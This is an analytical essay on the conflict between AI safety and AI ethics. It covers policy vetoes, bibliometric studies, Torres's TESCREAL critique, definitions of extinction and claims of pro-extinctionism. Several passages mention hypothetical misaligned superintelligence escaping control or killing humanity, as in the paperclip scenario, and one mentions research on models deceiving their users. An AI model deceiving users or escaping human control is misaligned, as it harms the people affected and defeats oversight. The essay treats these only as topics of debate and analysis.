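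In autumn 2025, by contrast, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, and SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. He vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted how employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. SB 7 was the closest of the three to the traditional concerns of AI ethics, and a supporter of Torres could fairly point to its veto. But Newsom objected that the bill was too broad and would burden businesses, much as he had objected to the catastrophic-risk bill a year earlier. Reluctance to regulate explains both vetoes at least as well as competition between AI safety and AI ethics does.

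In Washington, too, both causes have had a common opponent in accelerationism. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as an example of policy that favours acceleration over reducing risk. This shift disappointed anyone hoping for federal rules, whether on biased hiring software or on superintelligence. The bill to ban superintelligence that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026 is a clearer case of legislators choosing to focus on catastrophe. Even there, proving diversion would require showing that they would otherwise have worked on bias rather than on something unrelated to AI.

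Some AI safety policies conflict directly with the aims of AI ethics. People who fear a race to superintelligence may want only a handful of companies to build advanced models, since a few companies are easier to supervise and less likely to undercut one another on safety. But those companies would then have more power over their workers, their customers and perhaps their governments, which AI ethics counts among the harms. Keeping advanced chips out of poorer countries creates a similar conflict, and a government that was frightened enough of extinction might restrict civil liberties. Strict competition law could reduce the damage from having few developers, but governments would have to pass and enforce it. More public interest in AI would not resolve these conflicts, because the two sides want opposite things from the same law.

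### Researchers' time

Researchers' time is also limited, and publications are a record of how they spend it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Ethics accounted for 45.9 percent and safety for 44.6 percent, while 9.5 percent used the vocabulary of both. Safety has clearly not replaced ethics at these conferences. But two of the twelve specialise in ethics, and a good deal of safety research appears in company reports and on web forums, so research as a whole may not be so evenly split.

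Roytburg and Miller mainly studied how far apart the two groups are. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations joined authors from the same field. They also report that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, and conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. That conclusion is less secure, because the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Many individuals have also worked on both subjects, including 51 percent of those with at least two papers in the collection.

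Separation is also different from diversion, since two groups that seldom write together can both be growing. Roytburg and Miller deliberately take no position on the distraction argument, but they say the split has spread to policy and complain that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 largely neglects bias and fairness. That criticism is too harsh, because the report includes a section on bias.

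*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The most common was "noise and outliers", which means systems that fail when their data are messy or unusual. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. If these papers are representative of safety research, then money for safety mostly goes toward making existing systems more reliable, which should help a hospital or a bank's customers now.

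But the result depends on a very broad definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they collected plenty of ordinary engineering research by people who may never have thought about extinction. They left out the forums where the community that Torres criticises has much of its discussion, and their search ended in November 2023. Their review is a good reply to the claim that all safety research is about extinction. Torres and Ahmed are criticising a narrower group, and the review contains little information about how that group spends its money.

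The same two researchers later compared the fields directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). They collected 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. The totals are similar because of how they gathered the papers, so they don't show how large each field is. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" were typical of the ethics papers, while catastrophic risks and technical attacks on models came up more in the safety papers. Seven kinds of risk appeared often in both, including models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

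Over time the two sets of papers have grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble the average ethics paper. If safety were drawing ethicists away from their subject, one might instead expect papers at ethics conferences to look more and more like safety research. But the comparison would miss anyone who gave up ethics altogether, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the convergence may come from authors using the same AI tools to write.

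Swoboda and colleagues have examined the logic of the distraction argument most closely. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for it. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anybody. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Much of the evidence comes from Grunewald's review, so the paper is better read as an analysis of the argument than as a new test of it.

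They also concede that there may be some trade-offs. A developer worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased and abusive material from its training data, though this would be ineffective on some accounts of existential risk. If the developer has one team that could either clean the data or study whether the model deceives its users, it has to choose which to do first.

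## Torres's claim that AI safety and the AI race share one ideology

Torres's second argument against warnings of extinction is that AI safety and the leading AI companies grew out of the same movement, and that both want a posthuman future which only superintelligence can deliver. On this view, people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up disagree only about how to reach that future, and their debate leaves out the questions that AI ethicists ask. Torres would therefore object to the warnings even if they drew no money or attention away from AI ethics.

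### Common origins

Torres traces the movement to the Extropians, libertarian transhumanists of the early 1990s who hoped that technology would free people from ageing and other limits of the human body. In an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, Torres said the Extropians' mailing list brought together several people who later shaped the debate about AI. They included Bostrom, Ben Goertzel (who popularised the term AGI) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (now one of the best-known campaigners for a ban on superintelligence). Yudkowsky later founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel.

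In Torres's account, AI safety began when members of the movement noticed that the technologies they were counting on might kill everyone. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy responded to this danger by proposing to give up whole fields of research. Torres writes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky found this unacceptable because a posthuman utopia would be impossible without those technologies. They wanted to make superintelligence safe and then build it. Yudkowsky had at first been even more eager for it, and the institute he founded in 2000 originally had the mission "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence".

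The links to the companies are well documented. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little attention to safety. Many of them, and some of their first backers, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke enthusiastically to a friend about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in 2007, according to a New York Times profile that Torres quotes.

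Torres goes further and says that the TESCREAL ideologies sparked the race to build AGI. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that this account "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 extinction statement, attributes the race to competition between companies. He told Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, that ideologies "don't really matter that much".

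Torres's account of Elon Musk fits Hendrycks's view quite well. Torres told Tech Won't Save Us that Musk already wanted to colonise space and merge people with AI, and then found a moral justification for it in longtermism. Altman's remarks are better evidence that the ideas came before the ambition, at least when OpenAI began. But ordinary commercial rivalry explains why Google and Meta keep racing, and Altman's remarks don't.

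### The "family dispute"

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within a week. Many journalists described the episode as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Torres responded by the end of the year with an essay in Truthdig, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres asked readers to imagine a map of ideologies five feet square, with accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart and both about three feet from AI ethics. Torres wrote that the disagreements between accelerationists and effective altruists "should be understood as a family dispute", and added that family disputes can be vicious.

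The essay acknowledges that accelerationists and longtermists have serious disagreements. Guillaume Verdon, the engineer who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". Longtermists think the risk is high enough to justify government regulation, which most accelerationists oppose on principle. Accelerationists would rather release powerful systems openly, so that many good AGIs can restrain a bad one. Verdon also talks about maximising energy use, while longtermists want to maximise value, such as happiness.

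But Torres finds that the futures they describe are almost the same. Both include a huge population spread across galaxies, whose members need not have biological bodies. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, has written that if future people are well off enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Verdon wants to expand "the scope and scale of civilization". Torres also found people on the safety side who accept the similarity. When someone on Twitter asked if there was a word for a person who is an accelerationist about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, answered "doomer".

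Torres made the better-known version of the remark in early 2024, telling Dodds that the debate was a family dispute and that "what's missing" was all the questions AI ethicists ask about bias, discrimination and the environment. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* similarly complains that both camps assume AGI is imminent and so leave little room to discuss the people AI harms today.

Torres's map places people by the future they hope for. A map of what they want governments to do next year would look very different, with Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban, at one edge and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who compares slowing AI down to murder, at the other. A legislator would find the second map more useful. Some safety researchers also consider the ethicists' questions. Dodds also interviewed Hendrycks and Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, and both firmly rejected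 the idea that extinction risk makes present harms unimportant. They said that finding fair solutions to the nearer problems was a necessary step towards dealing with the later ones.

### Three kinds of extinction

If both sides want a posthuman future, it matters what the safety side means by preventing "human extinction". Torres (2023) distinguishes three possible meanings of the phrase in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, a Salon article published less than two weeks after the extinction statement. The table applies them to a standard example from the safety literature, in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies and continues to exist afterward.

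| Kind of extinction | Definition | Does it happen here? |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Our species dies out forever | Yes |
| Final | Our species dies out forever and leaves no successor | No, because the AI succeeds us |
| Normative | We leave a successor, but it lacks something a successor ought to have | Yes, if a successor ought to do more than make paperclips |

In a variation of this scenario, the AI still kills everyone, but it is conscious and happy, and it fills the galaxy with other happy minds. This would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. Whether it would also be normative extinction depends on what one requires of a successor. Someone who requires only consciousness and happiness would have to say no, and by that person's definition humanity would not have gone extinct, even though more than eight billion people had died.

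Torres therefore concludes that preventing extinction need not mean preserving *Homo sapiens*. They argue that TESCREALists ultimately care only about final and normative extinction, and would even welcome the end of our species if the right successors took over. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres quotes Bostrom, who defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and a paper in which MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves use "human" to cover any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Two people can therefore agree that we must avoid human extinction even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it.

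However, a broad definition doesn't show that the people who use it are indifferent to killing. Someone can count our descendants as human and still think it monstrous for them to murder us, and Torres acknowledges in the same article that one could still call such an event a horrible catastrophe. A 2013 essay by Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage is better evidence for Torres. They called billions of painful deaths "very bad", but said the loss of all future generations would be far worse.

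Many people who fear extinction have never thought about successors and just want themselves and their children to go on living. Torres assumed this in a remark about elites in May 2023. The Salon article also grants that not everyone who signed the statement is a TESCREAList. In the paperclip case the three definitions hardly matter, since someone who cares only about normative extinction has as much reason to stop that AI as someone who cares about *Homo sapiens*, and the two would disagree only after it was stopped.

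### From distraction to pro-extinctionism

Torres now writes mainly about what happens after success. The idea was already in the Salon article, but in 2023 Torres raised it alongside the complaint that extinction statements distract from serious harms. By July 2025, a footnote in the journal article suggested that one "might wish to classify" versions of the TESCREAL ideologies as pro-extinctionist. In September 2026, Torres wrote in bold type that the field's traditional aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist".

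Torres reasons that if missing out on a posthuman utopia counts as an existential catastrophe, an AI can avoid causing one only by bringing the utopia about. Because Torres limits the claim to the traditional aims of AI safety, it doesn't cover a researcher who joined the field last year to stop chatbots from deceiving people. An engineer who wants a model to do what its users intend can also succeed without any view about a posthuman future.

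In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) separates two groups that journalists tend to confuse. AI successionists want to build new digital beings and let them take our place. Most TESCREALists, according to Torres, would rather become posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist because both expect posthumans to take over from our species.

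Torres finds it totally implausible that posthumans and ordinary humans could live side by side, an objection Torres calls the "coexistence view", as opposed to the "replacement view". Torres sees no reason why posthumans would keep us once they ran the world, since we would have no economic or political use and would still consume resources they could use for other things. Amodei, for instance, has written hopefully about extending lifespans and modifying human biology. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, but thinks it would die out anyway.

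This prediction about consequences is a weak basis for calling somebody "pro-extinctionist". A person who sincerely wants coexistence and is wrong about whether it can last has made a terrible mistake, but doesn't favour extinction. The prediction also resembles safety researchers' warning that a much more capable, misaligned AI will remove us because we are using things it wants. Torres doubts that argument when Yudkowsky makes it about machines, yet relies on a very similar one about posthumans.

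Torres has more direct evidence about some individuals. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Gary Marcus, who had dismissed "end-of-the-world fantasies" a few weeks before, called the post terrifying and said that Torres had long warned of this. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) also quotes Scott Alexander's open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander wants to give scientists time to solve alignment, but he wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres reads him as a pro-extinctionist. The quoted words show only that he thinks we should build superintelligence eventually,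 but that belief is a large part of what Torres says AI safety and the AI race have in common.

In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (September 2026) accused utilitarians at AI companies of imagining a cosmos full of blissful AIs and of perhaps being willing to risk human extinction to get it. His accusation supports Torres's claim that such people exist and have influence. But he heads an organisation that, by Torres's estimate in Salon, gets at least 90 percent of its funding from the TESCREAL community. If safety researchers with such funding publicly attack pro-extinctionism, it can't be a belief that their whole field shares.

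### Does Torres fear losing control of AI?

In the 2025 journal article, Torres describes a superintelligence that kills everyone within a week, then says that they don't endorse the scenario and are "quite skeptical" of the doomers' position, citing Häggström's work among other sources. They say that *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how superintelligence might lead to disaster, is mostly science-fiction speculation. Adding detail to such a story makes it more believable but less likely to be true.

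Yet Torres also favours measures against catastrophes that could end our species, because of the suffering and early death they would involve. Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* reports that Torres once argued in the Washington Post that superintelligence could cause our extinction. In May 2026, Torres told Religion News Service that even in the best outcome of the AGI race, our species ends up "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

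The most direct statement of Torres's position on halting the AI race comes from a critic, the Rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, who says that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, "perhaps even permanent". Torres's own writing from autumn 2026 suggests the same view. In it, they present Joy's moratoria as the most obvious response to dangerous technologies and list the "out-of-control AI race" among the problems that newly elected Democrats must treat as urgent. Torres hopes that the planned institute can influence young progressives in Congress. In October, Torres wrote that they personally advocate only "debate and persuasion" in response to AI utopianism. The essay was about whether a handover of power to AI might lead to war, so Torres was probably ruling out violence, not legislation.

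Torres's warning about posthumans conflicts with the argument that hypothetical dystopias distract from the people AI harms now. It is consistent to doubt that a misaligned AI will kill us and still fear that posthumans will replace us. But posthumans are at least as speculative as misaligned superintelligence, and in most versions an aligned superintelligence has to create them. If talk of extinction is a distraction, so is talk of posthumans. Torres could answer that the ideology already influences powerful companies, so opposing it addresses a present problem. That is a good reason to write about Altman's beliefs, but Torres would have to stop claiming that talk of extinction is itself a waste of attention, and could object only to people who warn of extinction and still want superintelligence.

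Torres's own ethics raise a further difficulty. Torres holds, with some qualifications, an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of how it happens. If everybody freely chose to have no children and the species faded away, that would not be bad. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see what would be wrong with everybody freely choosing to become posthuman. Torres's objection therefore has to rest on consent, and in the October essay it largely does. They write that of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive, roughly 8.3 billion don't want superintelligence to take over. The number is rhetorical, but the argument is strong, and someone could accept it without believing that the whole movement wants humanity to go extinct.

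### Brennan's critique

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the two sides share some assumptions. Brennan compares an outsider in Silicon Valley to a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats, who would notice that they all believe in voting and free speech. Yudkowsky and Andreessen, similarly, both think that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

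Torres has recently used the term more loosely, which affects this objection. In Salon, Torres still required a TESCREAList to accept more than one of the seven ideologies. The looser definition no longer requires any particular combination of beliefs, but it makes the link between the ideology and the AI race nearly true by definition, so the link is less of a discovery. When Lazar called the concept "highly polemical", Torres told Religion News Service that this was "in the eye of the beholder" and that there was good reason to be upset, given how dangerous the movement is. Torres was defending the tone and did not answer Lazar's point about history.

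Brennan also suspects that Torres is objecting to analytic ethics, the branch of philosophy that tests moral principles against extreme cases. Torres often cites Yudkowsky's argument that one person should suffer fifty years of torture if this spares an unimaginably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that philosophers discuss equally repugnant cases all the time and hardly anyone acts on them. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, for example, consistently tells effective altruists not to take harmful jobs. But Brennan concedes that Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophical conclusions, and that the danger comes from this.

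Brennan thinks most of the dispute is about facts. Toby Ord, another co-founder of effective altruism, puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who saw no larger threat should take that seriously enough to consider banning aeroplanes for a while. Longtermists campaign about AI because they think it is more dangerous, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Yet Brennan ends by saying that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like, which is a question of values. The second explanation fits Torres's recent writing better, because someone who was certain that alignment would succeed could still share Torres's fear of what it would bring.

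Part of that fear depends on what counts as surviving. Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky, whom Torres calls a pro-extinctionist, is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have met. Uploading is a way to avoid dying if an upload with Brennan's memories and personality is still Brennan, but if the upload is only a copy, then replacing everyone with uploads means that everyone has died. Philosophers have argued about personal identity for centuries without settling the question, and it would be unwise to let a few companies settle it for everybody.

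### Where an idea comes from, and who might join forces

The history of AI safety cannot show whether its warnings are true. Johannes Kepler cast horoscopes, but he was right that the planets move in ellipses. Whether a superintelligence would escape human control depends on how such systems work, not on the mailing lists of the 1990s. Torres is mainly concerned with what the field is trying to achieve. Its origins are more relevant to that question, but the aims of its present members are better evidence than those of its founders.

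Häggström concedes that the heads of AI labs profess concern for safety while they race to build the technology. He treats accelerationists as a third party alongside AI ethics and AI safety, which allows three possible two-against-one alliances. Safety researchers could side with accelerationists against ethicists, and the "family dispute" implies that they fundamentally already do. Ethicists could side with accelerationists against safety researchers, since many in both groups regard extinction as a fantasy, but that alliance would break down over any proposed regulation. Ethicists and safety researchers could also unite against accelerationists, which Häggström considers the natural alliance because both want limits on what companies may build and release.

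Such an alliance could agree on a pause and then split over its purpose. Alexander would use the time to make superintelligence safe enough to build, while Torres would prefer that nobody ever built it. The two sides might stay together longer under Critch's proposal to Dodds, which would let "a diversely representative set of people" refuse a dangerous AI project before it goes ahead. Those people would refuse if Torres is right about the 8.3 billion.
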